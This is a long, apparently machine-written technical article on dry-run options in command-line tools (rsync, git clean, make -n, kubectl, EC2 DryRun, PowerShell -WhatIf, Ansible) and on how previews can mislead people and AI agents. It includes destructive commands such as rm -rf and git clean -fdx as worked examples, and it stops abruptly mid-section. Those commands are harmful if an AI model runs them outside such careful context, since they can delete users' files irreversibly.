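# Dry runs: listing what a command will affect before it runs

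## What a dry run is and what the flag means in different programs

In a dry run, a program reports what it would do and is meant to change nothing. People use dry runs before commands that are hard to undo, such as clearing out a directory, synchronising a backup or shutting down rented servers. Many programs turn this on with the option `--dry-run`, but the spelling varies, and what the report contains varies much more. AI agents, which are AI models that issue commands and act on the results, can also use dry runs.

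### From a command's text to its targets

A command is a line of text that names a program and passes it further words, called arguments. Arguments that begin with a hyphen, called options or flags, change how the program behaves. A target is a file, process, database, cloud resource or other object that the command would change or delete. A side effect is any change the program makes outside its own memory, such as deleting a file, sending a network request or starting another program. A mode can therefore have side effects even if it changes no files.

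An agent's command passes through several layers before it takes effect. The model produces the command as text. The harness, the software around the model, applies its operator's rules (run the command, block it, or refer it to a person) and passes allowed commands to a shell such as bash. The shell splits the line into words, replaces variables and wildcards with their values, and starts the program. The program determines what to act on only after it starts, by reading its arguments and inspecting the disk or the network. Its output returns to the model as text by the same route.

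Git keeps the history of a project's files, and `git clean -fdx` deletes the files that Git does not track, starting from the current directory. According to Git's manual page for the command, `-f` is required by default before Git deletes anything, `-d` extends the deletion into untracked directories, and `-x` turns off the standard ignore rules, so that files the project normally hides from Git are deleted too. The command does not name the files it will delete. It deletes nothing in a fresh copy of a project, but in a directory where somebody has worked for a month, it might delete uncommitted notes and a local settings file full of passwords, along with the old build products that the person probably wanted to remove.

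The harness receives identical text in both cases. A rule or a person reading that text can tell that the command is dangerous in general, but not what it would destroy here. The program calculates its targets only when it runs. A dry run performs that calculation and prints the result without acting on it, so it can be more useful than studying the command, however closely.

A dry run is one way to get a preview, which is any report of a command's expected effects obtained before it runs. Janetakis, in *CLI Tools That Support Previews, Dry Runs or Non-Destructive Actions*, describes another, a home-made preview for deleting files: run `find . -name "PATTERN"` to list the matches, then run the same line again with `-delete` on the end. The second execution, which the preview describes, is the real run. The prompts of `rm -i` are not a dry run, because answering "yes" deletes the file immediately.

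### Five kinds of answer

Programs return five rather different things under the name.

Most people probably think of a dry run as printing a *list of targets*, such as the files or servers a command would affect. A *list of commands* gives the steps and leaves the reader to work out what they would touch. For example, the step `rm -rf build/*` does not name any of the files it would delete. A *difference between present and future state* compares what exists now with what would exist afterwards, so it can show that a setting would change from one value to another, which a bare list of names cannot.

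The other two are a *validity check*, which establishes that the system receiving a request would accept it as well formed and allowed by its rules, and a *permission check*, which establishes that this caller may make the request. Neither has to report anything beyond what the caller already typed. Both pass when the command is about to succeed, even if it would do harm, as with a well-formed, authorised request to delete the wrong database.

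| Command or mode | What it gives | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| `rsync --dry-run` (copies directory trees) | Files it would transfer or delete | List of targets |
| `git clean -n` | Untracked files it would delete | List of targets |
| PowerShell `-WhatIf` | One line per operation and object | List of targets |
| `make -n` (builds software from recipes) | Commands it would run | List of commands |
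| `terraform plan` (manages cloud resources from a written configuration) | Resources it would create, alter or destroy | Difference between states |
| Ansible check mode | For each task, whether it would change anything | Difference between states, often a coarse one |
| `kubectl --dry-run=server` (controls a Kubernetes cluster) | Whether the server would accept the request, and the resulting object | Validity check |
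| `kubectl --dry-run=client` | The object it would send | Nearest to a list of targets |
| Amazon EC2 `DryRun` | Whether the caller may perform the operation | Permission check |
| `rm -i` | A question before each deletion | None; it is a prompt |

One program can fit more than one category. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has a server-side and a client-side dry run under the same flag, and the word after the equals sign selects between them. In the server-side version, as designed in Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the server checks the request, applies any automatic modifications and merges the result with the existing object, but does not store it. The client-side version only prints the object that `kubectl` would send, without sending it, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*.

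### A promise by each program's author

The operating system does not enforce dry runs. When a shell starts a program, it passes the arguments as plain strings, and the string `--dry-run` has no special meaning to Linux, macOS or Windows. If the program then requests a deletion, the operating system carries it out as usual. The program's own code must skip the deletion, and a programmer has to write such a check for every operation that changes something. A script that never reads its arguments will accept `--dry-run` without an error and make all its changes for real.

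Even professionally developed software can have a dry run that makes real changes. Red Hat's bug report OCPBUGS-58461 describes a case in version 4.15 of OpenShift, the company's platform built on Kubernetes. The reporter used `oc`, OpenShift's command-line client, to run the deletion of an image tag with `--dry-run=client`, and the image was still listed afterward. When the reporter ran it again with `--dry-run=server`, the client printed that the tag was "deleted (server dry run)", and the next listing was empty. The same server option printed a line of the same form for a stored secret but did not delete it.

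Red Hat's release note attributes the problem to an incorrect implementation of the option in that one subcommand, and a later release fixed it. One defect doesn't show how common such defects are. But the output gave no sign of this one. A person or an agent who read "server dry run" on the screen had every reason to continue, and could discover the loss only by checking the server again.

### Permission, convention, omission: EC2, PowerShell and Ansible

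Amazon EC2 rents out virtual servers, called instances, which programs control by sending requests to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Many of these requests accept a `DryRun` parameter, which makes AWS check whether the request is authorized without carrying it out. AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* describes using the parameter to test an access policy by creating a test user, attaching the policy, and making a request as that user. Its example is checking whether a user can terminate a particular instance, without actually terminating it.

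The reply is `DryRunOperation` if the user has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. AWS's *TerminateInstances* specifies that both arrive as error responses, so a script that treats every error as a failure will misread `DryRunOperation`. It is a more serious mistake to take `DryRunOperation` to mean that the deletion is safe. An agent using an account with sweeping permissions gets that reply whether it is about to shut down a scratch machine or the server running the company's payroll. The reply is suitable for testing access policy but close to worthless as a preview of a deletion, and it looks more reassuring the broader the account's permissions are.

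The meaning of `DryRun` varies even within AWS. In the key-management service, KMS, it also verifies that the caller has specified the parameters correctly, according to AWS's guide to testing KMS permissions, and only certain operations support it. AWS adds support one service at a time. Kinesis Data Streams, which carries continuous flows of records, gained a `DryRun` parameter on 1 September 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026). There it checks, without reading or writing any data, whether a request would succeed.

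PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, comes nearest to a shared convention. It supplies a preview flag, `-WhatIf`, to any command whose definition declares support for it. The command's developer then calls a built-in method, `ShouldProcess`, just before each change. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* shows the result in a directory of three files. `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` prints one line per file, and the last line names `importantfile.txt`, which doesn't appear in the command itself.

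The programmer passes the target's name to `ShouldProcess` and puts the deletion inside an `if` that depends on the returned value. Under `-WhatIf`, the method prints its description and returns false, so the deletion never runs. Marquette places the call as close to the change as possible, so that the setup and validation code still runs and the user sees any errors it produces. This is sensible advice, but it means that everything outside the `if` runs for real.

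A PowerShell command can accept `-WhatIf` and ignore it. MCPmag's *PowerShell Pipeline* (2015) explains that declaring support for the flag only makes PowerShell recognise it and does not configure any behaviour. A function that declares support but calls `$file.Delete()` outside any `ShouldProcess` test will delete the file even when the user passes `-WhatIf`.

`-WhatIf` works by setting a variable, `$WhatIfPreference`, to true inside the function, and the built-in commands that the function calls pick it up. Functions in a script module do not pick it up when a different script module calls them. Two modules can therefore each preview correctly when tested alone but make real changes when one calls the other. Marquette calls this "very dangerous", recommends passing the flag explicitly at every call, and mentions an open proposal to fix it.

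Ansible's dry run, called check mode, can instead leave things out. Ansible configures groups of machines from a file of tasks, and each task uses a module, a small program for one sort of job. In check mode, a module should predict whether its task would change anything, but the `command` module, which runs any command the user chooses, mostly can't. Ansible's documentation rates the module's support for check mode as partial because "the command itself is arbitrary", and the source code in *command.py* still has the same rating in a much later version.

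Two optional settings, `creates` and `removes`, determine how check mode handles such a task. Each names a file. If a task runs a script called `make_database.sh` and its author has added `creates: /path/to/database`, the module looks for that path in check mode and reports a change if it is missing. This predicts whether the script would run but doesn't show what it would do. If the author has supplied neither setting, Ansible skips the task, so the preview omits what may be the only step somebody wrote by hand because no standard module could do it.

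Skipping a task at least avoids making changes, but the person who writes the task can turn this off. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* warns that a task with the line `check_mode: no` makes its changes even during a check-mode run. There are fair reasons to include that line, since later tasks may need the output of an earlier one. But whether an Ansible dry run changes anything then depends on the task file as well as on Ansible.

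### The short flag -n

The `-n` flag requests a dry run in `rsync`, `make` and `git clean`, but not in every program.

`git clean -n` shows what Git would remove without removing anything, but `git commit -n` makes the commit. In `commit`, `-n` is short for `--no-verify`, which bypasses the pre-commit and commit-msg hooks, according to Git's manual page for the command. Hooks are scripts that run automatically at set moments, and a project's pre-commit hook may run the tests or search for passwords about to enter the history. Someone who types `-n` expecting a dry run therefore makes a real commit without those checks. The dry-run option for `commit` is `--dry-run`, which `git commit --short` also turns on because `--short` only formats dry-run output. Other Git commands accept `--no-verify`, but only `commit` shortens it to `-n`, according to *Git* (2023), a guide to skipping hooks.

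In bash, `-n` makes the shell read commands without executing them, which GNU's *The Set Builtin* recommends as a way to find syntax errors. `bash -n cleanup.sh` leaves the disk unchanged, but it doesn't list the files the script would delete, so no output means only that bash could parse the script. Interactive shells ignore the option. If an agent in an interactive session sends `set -n` as a precaution and then sends a deletion command, the deletion will still run.

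`cp -n` copies files. The long form in Arch Linux's manual page is `--no-clobber`, and the option makes `cp` silently skip any file that already exists at the destination and copy all the others. A successful copy normally prints nothing either, so someone expecting a preview could conclude that there was nothing to copy when `cp` may have just copied everything. The option is deprecated in GNU `cp` because its exit status differs from that on other platforms.

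In `kubectl`, `-n` is short for `--namespace` and takes the name of the section of the cluster to act in, according to Kubernetes' reference page. `kubectl delete pods --all -n staging` therefore deletes every pod (a running unit of one or more containers) in the section called `staging`. Design guidance does not settle what `-n` should mean. PatternFly's *Command-line interface handbook*, a guide for designers of command-line programs, offers model help text for `--dry-run`, but its sample program on the same page uses `-n` for `--name`.

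If an agent guesses a dry-run flag that the program doesn't have, the program will usually reject the line and do nothing, which wastes only a second. But if the flag has another meaning, or the program ignores arguments it doesn't recognise, the command runs for real. A similar command is a poor guide to what a flag means, as `git clean` and `git commit` show. Memory is also unreliable because developers add and retire these options. An agent that learned about Kinesis before September 2026 would not know of its `DryRun`, and *KEP-576* provides for removing an older yes-or-no form of the `kubectl` flag. It is safer to read the help text for the exact subcommand in the installed version, then use the long spelling of the flag. The same applies to whoever writes the harness, since a rule that allows any line containing `-n` would allow both `git commit -n` and the `kubectl` deletion above.

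### Four tests of a preview

Finding a program's dry-run flag shows only that its author intended a dry run. The answers to four more questions determine whether the result is a sound basis for the real run.

1. **Does the preview change nothing?** The `oc` defect and Ansible's `check_mode: no` both fail here, and this is the worst place to fail, because the damage is done while the user is still being careful.
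2. **Is it complete?** A complete preview names every target that the real run would affect. An Ansible preview that skips a hand-written command is incomplete even if every line in it is true. EC2's `DryRun` adds no targets to the ones in the request, so a positive reply cannot settle the question.
3. **Does it match the real run?** A preview can name every target and still be wrong about what happens to them, or the real run can fail halfway. Janetakis finds Terraform's plans well worth having but warns of subtle differences that come to light only when the user applies them.
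4. **Is it still current?** A stale preview is one made from a state that has changed by the time of the real run. Someone may save a new file between `git clean -n` and `git clean -f`. Permissions go stale as well: AWS recommends waiting five minutes after a policy change before testing it, because the change can take several minutes to spread, and a permission check inside that window may give the old answer.

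## Lists of files: rsync --dry-run and git clean -n

rsync and Git both answer a dry run with a list of files, which is usually what someone wants to see before a deletion. rsync copies a directory tree to another place, on the same machine or over a network, and people use it mainly for backups and mirrors. With the option `--delete`, it also removes files from the destination that the source doesn't have. `git clean` only removes.

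### How rsync chooses files

rsync compares each file in the source with the file at the same path in the destination. By default this is a "quick check" of size and time of last modification, according to rsync's manual page. If either differs, rsync transfers the file. If both match, it leaves the contents alone, though it may still correct attributes such as permissions. The `--checksum` option compares the contents of same-sized files as well, which can be much slower because both sides have to read them in full.

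With `--delete`, rsync also removes anything in the destination directories it is synchronising that has no counterpart in the source. It does not delete files excluded from the transfer unless the user adds `--delete-excluded`. If rsync hits a read error on the source side, it switches deletion off, because a network disk that dropped out briefly could otherwise look like an empty source, and rsync would empty the backup to match.

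With `--dry-run`, rsync compares both trees by the same rules as in a real run and prints the changes it would make, but it sends no file contents and leaves the destination unchanged. If the destination is on another machine, rsync still has to connect to it, which is a fairly harmless side effect.

### What the dry run prints

The rsync option `--itemize-changes`, or `-i`, prints one coded line per change. According to the manual, these lines should be identical in a dry run and in the real run that follows it, and any difference is a bug unless it results from "intentional trickery", which the manual leaves undefined, or a system call failure. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to write or delete a file. It can fail because the disk is full or the permissions forbid it, and a dry run can't detect this because it never makes the request.

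The promise covers only the itemized lines. Most other output should match too, but the transfer statistics can't, because a dry run sends no file data. The figures for "bytes sent", "bytes received" and "literal data" (file contents sent because the destination had nothing matching) are too small. The "speedup" figure, which divides the total size of the files by the bytes exchanged, comes out as if no file had needed copying. A dry run of a first backup of 40 gigabytes would therefore report very little traffic and an enormous speedup. Someone who wants to know how much rsync will copy can add `--stats` and read "Total transferred file size", which the manual doesn't list as unreliable.

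A dry run can also print nothing, because rsync is silent by default and `--dry-run` doesn't change that. McCutchen (2007), in *Rsync shouldn't display a meaningless speedup on a dry run*, proposed correcting the manual to make clear that the option "turns off action without turning on verbosity". The command `rsync -a --delete --dry-run notes/ backup/` prints nothing whether it would delete no files or ten thousand.

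The manual recommends adding `-v` or `-i` to `--dry-run`. With `-v` alone, rsync prints the names of the files it would transfer but doesn't show which are new and which would be overwritten. `-i` shows the difference, and if it prints nothing and there was no error, rsync found nothing to change.

### One slash and --delete

Suppose a directory `notes` contains `done.txt`, `ideas.txt` and `todo.txt`. The destination, `backup`, has an identical `done.txt`, a shorter and older `todo.txt`, and a `draft.txt` that somebody has since removed from `notes`. It also has an unrelated directory, `photos`, with one picture in it.

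A slash at the end of the source path tells rsync to copy the directory's contents, and leaving it off tells rsync to copy the directory itself, by name. The option `-a` (archive mode) includes subdirectories and preserves times, permissions and most other attributes. With the slash, `rsync -ai --delete --dry-run notes/ backup/` prints six lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*deleting photos/cat.jpg` | Delete the picture |
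| `*deleting photos/` | Delete the directory that held it |
| `*deleting draft.txt` | Delete the draft |
| `.d..t...... ./` | Set the modification time of `backup` itself to that of `notes` |
| `>f+++++++++ ideas.txt` | Create this file |
| `>f.st...... todo.txt` | Replace this file, whose size and time differ |

The order can vary, since it depends on when rsync deletes files. Each code for a change other than a deletion has eleven characters. The first gives the kind of update (`>` for a file arriving, `.` for an item whose contents stay as they are), and the second gives the type of item (`f` for a file, `d` for a directory). The other nine are for attributes, starting with checksum, size, time and permissions. A letter marks an attribute that would change, a dot marks one that wouldn't, and a row of plus signs means the item is new. `done.txt` gets no line because it passes the quick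 check.

The last line of the table matters as much as the deletions, because rsync would replace the old `todo.txt`, and its contents would be lost unless the user has asked for backups with `--backup`. The `t` means only that the times differ, so it would also appear if somebody had edited the copy in `backup` more recently than the one in `notes`. rsync would then overwrite the newer work with the older, unless run with `--update`, which makes it skip files that are newer at the destination.

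Without the slash, `rsync -ai --delete --dry-run notes backup/` prints something quite different:

```
cd+++++++++ notes/
>f+++++++++ notes/done.txt
>f+++++++++ notes/ideas.txt
>f+++++++++ notes/todo.txt
```

rsync would now create `backup/notes` and put all three files in it. It would delete nothing, because it is synchronising `backup/notes` and not `backup`. `done.txt` appears as a new file even though an identical copy is sitting one level up.

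In *Rsync --dry-run issue*, a user called shivams had already copied one of two files to the destination and was confused when the dry run listed both. shivams had left off the trailing slash on the source directory. The preview was correct, because without the slash rsync would copy the directory itself into the destination, as the directory name at the start of each path showed.

Either form can be right, but someone who wants `backup/notes` and types the slash by accident loses the photos. Many shells add that slash automatically when completing a directory name. A third form, `notes/*`, would delete nothing here, because the shell expands the wildcard first and rsync receives individual file names instead of a request to synchronise the whole directory.

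An older version of rsync's manual advised people to use `-n` "until you get used to the behavior of --delete". That seems too weak, because experience gives little protection against a one-character mistake in a path, especially a path that a script or an agent has assembled. The current manual recommends a dry run without suggesting that experienced users can skip it.

The user can also use the preview to limit deletions in the real run. The table above lists three, so the user can add `--max-delete=3`. If rsync then finds more to delete, perhaps because files have changed since the preview, it skips the rest after three deletions, prints a warning and normally exits with error code 25. The three files it deletes may not be the ones listed in the preview.

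### Where rsync's preview and real run have differed

The most worrying documented case involves `--remove-source-files`, which deletes each source file once the destination has it. Yikes (2021, *rsync conceals file deletions from reporting*) put `foo.txt` in both source and destination and asked rsync to report removals. The dry run printed nothing, but the same command without `-n` printed "sender removed foo.txt" and deleted the file from the source.

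Legovini (2021), replying for Ubuntu under the same title, reproduced the problem and agreed that it was a bug, but rated its importance "Wishlist". Legovini suggested that rsync's own developers fix it, since Ubuntu would otherwise have to maintain a separate patch through every release. Yikes had asked for removal messages, not itemized output, so the manual's promise may not strictly apply, but a user who relied on the preview could still lose a file. As Yikes points out, understating what the real run will destroy is much worse than overstating it.

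A dry run also leaves file transfers out of the log written by `--log-file`, as Samba Bugzilla's *rsync fails to log files "sent" with options* records. McCutchen reproduced this in 2008 and found that the log still included the other itemized entries. Wayne Davison, who maintained rsync, explained that it doesn't log transfers that don't really happen, and suggested changing the screen output with `--out-format` instead. Jerome (2015) reported the problem again in *dry run gives incomplete log*, and the developers closed the report as "WONTFIX". Someone who saves a preview for a colleague to approve should therefore save what rsync prints on the screen, because the log would leave out every overwritten file.

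A dry run can also differ from a real run because it doesn't create missing directories at the destination. Later steps rely on those directories, so the dry run has to proceed as if they existed. McCutchen (2007), in *Rsync tries to delete in dir it didn't create due to --dry-run*, produced an error about a directory that rsync had never made, using only a source with one subdirectory and an empty destination. A test script from rsync's developers covers a similar bug, now fixed, in which a missing directory made the dry run skip its `--delete-after` pass. That pass finds the files to delete, so the preview could have left out deletions that the real run would make.

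Most of these reports are old, and rsync is still under development. Tridgell (2026) announced a new version in August in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*. But the command `rsync` doesn't always start this program. Apple replaced it in macOS 15.4 with openrsync, a separate implementation, according to heise online's *macOS Sequoia*. The entry for `-n` in OpenBSD's manual for openrsync states that the option does not modify the destination, but includes no promise that the output will match a real run's. It is worth running `rsync --version` before relying on that match.

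### What git clean removes

A file is untracked if nobody has added it to the project's Git record. An untracked file is also ignored if it matches a pattern in a file such as `.gitignore`. People sometimes use these patterns to keep private files out of the shared history, so an ignored file may be the only copy.

By default, `git clean` skips untracked directories and ignored files. The `-d` flag includes untracked directories, and `-x` includes ignored files. Capital `-X` removes only ignored files, which Git's manual suggests for rebuilding everything while keeping manually created files. `-e` protects files that match an extra pattern. If the user names a path, `-d` has no effect because Git removes all matching untracked files at any depth.

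`git clean` also skips untracked nested repositories, which are directories inside the project with their own Git history, unless the user types `-f` twice. Deleting one could destroy its history along with its files, including work that nobody has copied elsewhere.

The requirement for even one `-f` comes from the `clean.requireForce` setting, which is true by default. Without `-f`, `-n` or the interactive option `-i`, Git stops and prints an error that doesn't list the files it would delete. Users can turn this setting off. In a discussion on Git's mailing list that began with Hamano (2024), in *what should "git clean -n -f [-d] [-x] &lt;pattern&gt;" do?*, the developer Jeff King called the default "a pointless roadblock" and said he had kept it off since 2007. With the setting off, `git clean` deletes files if the user forgets `-n`.

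### A whole directory on one line

In Git 2.51, `git clean` uses the same loop in *clean.c* for dry runs and real runs. For each file on its list, Git either deletes the file or, under `-n`, skips the deletion. It then prints "Would remove" in a dry run and "Removing" in a real one. Both runs therefore choose their targets with the same code, but `-n` counts every skipped deletion as a success, so it can list a file that the real run fails to remove.

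When Git would remove an entire untracked directory, it prints only the directory's name. It lists items inside only if something there would remain.

Consider a project with an untracked file `scratch.txt`, an ignored file `settings.env`, and an untracked directory `drafts` containing two chapters and an ignored file of passwords, `keys.env`. These are the results, leaving out the words "Would remove":

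| Preview | Names printed | Files a real run with the same flags would delete |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean -n` | `scratch.txt` | `scratch.txt` |
| `git clean -nd` | `drafts/ch1.txt`, `drafts/ch2.txt`, `scratch.txt` | The same three |
| `git clean -ndx` | `drafts/`, `scratch.txt`, `settings.env` | All five, including `drafts/keys.env` |

The last two previews have three lines each, but `-ndx` would delete two more files, and one of them, `keys.env`, doesn't appear in the output. With `-d` alone, Git leaves `keys.env` in place, so it lists the chapters separately. With `-x` added, Git would delete everything in `drafts`, so it prints a single line for the directory. A command that deletes more can therefore produce a shorter preview, so the number of lines is a poor guide to how much will be deleted.

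The single line for `drafts/` is an incomplete preview, because `git clean` would also delete the files in the directory. The line would look the same whether the directory was empty or held a year of work. Running `find drafts -type f` lists the files. rsync's dry run is more complete because it prints a deletion line for every item, as it did for `cat.jpg`.

According to a Git commit message, an earlier version of `git clean` printed only the name of the top directory, even when Git kept that directory because it contained a nested repository. It did not list the subdirectories it had deleted. The fix introduced the current recursive function, which handles both dry runs and real runs.

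Because the dry run shares code with the real run, it can also expose a fault in Git itself that the manual would not reveal. *BUG* (jones.noamle, 2013) describes running `git clean -dn -- ba/ca j`, where `j` did not exist. The dry run listed the whole of `ba` for removal, although the user had named only its subdirectory `ca`.

Another Git commit message describes how `git clean -fd` deleted files inside a nested repository despite the rule requiring a second `-f`. An ignored file in that repository was enough to trigger the deletion. A dry run with the same flags would probably have shown this too.

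### Previewing one command and running another

That condition is easy to break. Someone types `git clean -n`, sees `scratch.txt`, decides it can go, and types `git clean -fdx`. In the example above, the preview correctly lists one file, but the real run deletes five because it adds `-d` and `-x`.

Reference material makes the mistake easier. The sample commands at the top of one online copy of Git's manual page include a plain `git clean -n` to show what Git would delete, followed by `-f -d` and `-f -x` to delete more. None of the samples combines `-n` with `-d` or `-x`. If a person copies one line to preview and another to delete, the preview won't cover everything the second command can delete. An agent that has learned these commands separately could make the same mistake.

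rsync has its own versions of the problem. The user might preview without `--delete` and then add it, or lose the trailing slash when retyping the path. Adding `--delete-excluded` to the real run exposes files that were safe in the preview.

The simplest protection is to write the full command and add the dry-run flag to it. For Git, this means running `git clean -fdx -n`, reading the list, and then rerunning the command with only the `-n` removed. This works because Git deletes nothing when `-n` is present, whether it comes before or after `-f`.

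Contributors disputed that behaviour in the 2024 discussion. Hamano thought Git should perhaps reject `-n` and `-f` together, or obey whichever came last. But Hamano saw that obeying the last would be a dangerous change, since `git clean -n -f` would start deleting files. Another contributor, Sergey Organov, objected that neither rule would let anyone preview `git clean -f -f`, and wanted a dry run to show exactly what would happen without `-n`.

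Hamano replied that Git's developers had added `-n` primarily as one half of a choice between doing the work and not doing it, rather than as a dry run. Hamano, who had introduced the doubled `-f` in 2009, also called it "an utter mistake". Organov then sent a patch that kept `-n` and `-f` usable together, and its explanation of `-n` is now in the manual.

Organov had the better argument, at least for anyone who wants a preview to match the real run. If Git rejected `-n` and `-f` together, users would have to remove `-n` and add `-f` after each preview. In version 2.51, a second `-f` takes effect even with `-n`, so `git clean -ndff` lists the nested repositories that `git clean -ndf` leaves out.

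### Mistaking a dry run for a real one

rsync's promise of matching output has a cost. In March 2020 T. Shandelman, who used rsync almost every day, complained on its mailing list that a dry run seemed to print exactly what a real run prints. Shandelman had repeatedly been puzzled to find that files hadn't moved, and only later remembered the `-n`. Long jobs were the worst. Shandelman asked for a warning at the very end of the output.

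Korb (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, answered that rsync already marks dry runs in its output. If the user adds `-v`, the last line gives the total size and the speedup, followed by "(DRY RUN)". The rsync release notes describe this suffix as a reminder that no updates were made.

The reminder is easy to lose, though. It is part of the summary that `-v` turns on, so a dry run with `-i` alone doesn't print it. Filtering the output to show only deletions also removes it, because it is on the last line. Git's wording is safer because "Would remove" appears on every line, so it is still there when only part of the output is kept.

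An agent can make Shandelman's mistake too. It can normally check the command it sent for `-n`. But if it ran a script that calls rsync with `--dry-run`, the flag doesn't appear in that command, and a harness that shortens long output may cut off the summary. The agent would then see only a list of files with codes that look like completed transfers. It could report that the backup is finished and delete the originals, destroying the only copy.

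Repeating the dry run with `-i` is an easy way to check that the real run succeeded. If it did, rsync should find nothing left to change and print nothing, except where the destination can't store an attribute exactly (some Windows file systems record times only to the nearest two seconds). If rsync prints the full original list again, the earlier command was probably also a dry run.

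## Printed commands: make -n and why it still runs some of them

rsync and Git can list files in a dry run because their own code does the copying and deleting. `make` hands that work to other programs, so its dry run prints the commands it would give them. It also has to run some of those commands to find out what the others are.

### Rules, recipes and timestamps

`make` brings files up to date by following instructions in a text file called a makefile. Programmers mostly use it to compile software. Each rule in the makefile names an output (called a "target" in GNU's manual for make, 2023), the files that the target depends on (its prerequisites), and a recipe of shell commands that produces it. A recipe can also change or delete files that its rule doesn't name. `make` runs the recipe if the target is missing or if any prerequisite was modified more recently. It first updates any prerequisites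 that have their own rules, so after an edit to one source file it recompiles that file and then relinks the program. Some rules name an action instead of a file, such as `clean`, whose recipe usually deletes everything the other recipes have built.

The manual warns that `make` "does not know anything about how the recipes work". `make` compares timestamps, fills in its own variables in the recipe and passes the resulting text to a shell.

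### What the printed lines leave out

With `-n`, `make` does the same comparison and prints the recipes that need to run. The output includes lines that start with `@`, which a real run executes without printing, according to GNU. If the user adds `-W` and a file name, `make` treats that file as newly modified, so `make -n -W defs.h` shows which recipes would run after an edit to `defs.h`.

`make` fills in variables before printing, so the preview can expose a mistake that is hard to see in the makefile. Suppose a `clean` recipe contains `rm -rf $(BUILD)/*` and a typo elsewhere has left `BUILD` empty. `make -n clean` prints `rm -rf /*`, which, if run, would delete nearly everything the user has permission to delete.

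If `BUILD` is correctly set to `out`, the preview prints `rm -rf out/*`, and the reader has to run something like `find out` to see the files. A line such as `./tools/reset.sh` is even less informative, since the reader has to open the script to work out what it does.

The preview can also list too many files. The manual's sample `clean` recipe deletes the program `edit` and eight object files. `make -n clean` would print all nine names even if none of the files existed, because `make` doesn't check whether the arguments of `rm` exist.

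### Why a line containing $(MAKE) runs

The help text for `make` describes `-n` as "Don't actually run any commands; just print them." A bug report from OpenJDK, the open-source Java project, quotes that text and notes that `make -n all` "starts building stuff".

One reason this can happen is recursion, in which a recipe starts a second `make`. Large projects often have a separate makefile in each directory, and the top one contains lines such as `cd subdir && $(MAKE)`. The variable `MAKE` holds the name of the program the user started, so the same version handles the whole project. But the first `make` hasn't read the makefile in `subdir`, and it can't print recipes it hasn't read. GNU's *How the MAKE Variable Works* describes the solution, which works like this under `-n`:

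1. The first `make` prints the line.
2. It then passes the line to the shell despite `-n`, and the shell starts the second `make`.
3. The second `make` receives `MAKEFLAGS`, an environment variable (a named piece of text that a program passes to the programs it starts). The first `make` has put the letter `n` there, and the second acts as if the user had typed it as an option, as GNU's *Communicating Options to a Sub-make* explains.
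4. The second `make` reads its own makefile and prints its recipes without running them.

In a discussion started by Jonny (2022), a user called MadScientist demonstrated this with two rules, the first containing `$(MAKE) recurse` and the second `@echo hi`. A normal run printed `make recurse` and then `hi`. With `-n`, the second line was `echo hi`, so the second `make` had started but not run its recipe.

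Putting `+` at the start of any other line in a makefile makes that line run under `-n` too. *MAKE(1P)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, which reproduces the standard for Unix-like systems, requires this of `make` in general, not only GNU's version.

### A search for seven characters

`make` doesn't check whether a line really starts another `make`. In GNU's source code, the program looks for a `+` at the start of the line and, if there isn't one, searches the text for `$(MAKE)` or `${MAKE}`. Either is enough to make the whole line run. Consider this rule:

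```
reset:
	rm -f cache.db; touch cache.db; echo "Now run $(MAKE)"
```

`make -n reset` deletes `cache.db` and creates an empty file in its place, even though the line mentions `make` only in a message. The only sign that the line ran is the output of `echo`, "Now run make", which appears on its own line after the printed command.

A comment containing `$(MAKE)` has the same effect. `make` passes comments inside recipes to the shell with the rest of the line, so the search finds `$(MAKE)` in `rm -f cache.db # $(MAKE) will rebuild it`. The dry run then deletes the file but prints the same output as if it had deleted nothing.

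GNU specifies that the exception applies only to marked lines, so the other lines in the same rule do not run. This limits the damage, but a marked line can then run without the earlier steps it depends on.

### The log directory that didn't exist

Sumegi (2022) described a case of this in *GNU Make bug report*. One recipe created a directory with `mkdir logs`, and the next contained the line `$(MAKE) external_target | tee logs/external_task.log`. The `|` sends the output of the second `make` to `tee`, which copies it to the screen and the log file.

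The real run worked. With `-n`, `make` printed `mkdir logs` without running it, then ran the whole next line because it contained `$(MAKE)`. The second `make` correctly printed its recipe, but `tee` couldn't open a log file in a directory that didn't exist, and the first `make` stopped with an error. Sumegi saw the same behaviour in versions 3.82 and 4.3, and it was making release checks fail needlessly when they used the dry run.

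The error was in some ways lucky. If `logs` had been left over from an earlier build, `tee` would have replaced the old log with the output of the dry run. Anyone investigating the earlier build would then have found a list of commands that nobody had run.

Dorey (2022), replying on the same mailing list, proposed running `tee` only if the directory exists, and pointed out that this would still write to an existing log under `-n`. Dorey's other suggestion was to look for `n` in `MAKEFLAGS` and leave out the `tee` during a dry run. Smith (2022), who maintains GNU `make`, offered a neater test for the flag:

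```
DRYRUN = $(findstring n,$(word 1,$(MAKEFLAGS)))
```

Smith also mentioned putting `+` in front of `mkdir`, so that make creates the directory even in a dry run. This removes the error, but the dry run then makes more changes to the disk. Testing for the flag is better because it is the only one of these fixes that doesn't change the disk.

But Smith's expression can mistake a real run for a dry run, and the run would then lose its log. This can happen when the user gives no short options, because the first word of `MAKEFLAGS` can then be a long option that contains an `n`, such as `--no-print-directory`. The release notes for GNU make 4.4, which came out that October, recommend `$(firstword -$(MAKEFLAGS))` to get the short options. The extra hyphen keeps a long option from being the first word.

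### Could make do better?

Smith thought that this is not a bug and that there is "no possible way that make could do anything 'better'". People who write recursive makefiles have to write recipes that can handle `-n`.

To run only the part of the line that starts the second `make`, the first `make` would have to parse shell commands and split them at `|`, `;`, `&&` and `||`. Dorey asked whether Sumegi really wanted that, when a makefile can also choose an interpreter that isn't a shell, such as Perl. According to GNU's manual, the program "does not try to understand shell syntax". Even with a perfect parser, running only the `$(MAKE)` part of `cd subdir && $(MAKE)` would cause the second `make` to read the wrong makefile, because the `cd` wouldn't have run.

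Sumegi then suggested replacing the `$(MAKE)` variable with a special function that could only start another `make`, so that nothing else could run along with it. Smith answered that people need all of the shell's features around these calls. A line containing only `$(MAKE)` and its arguments already does what Sumegi wanted, and problems arise only when the author adds other commands to it.

I'll-defined expectations account for part of the disagreement.

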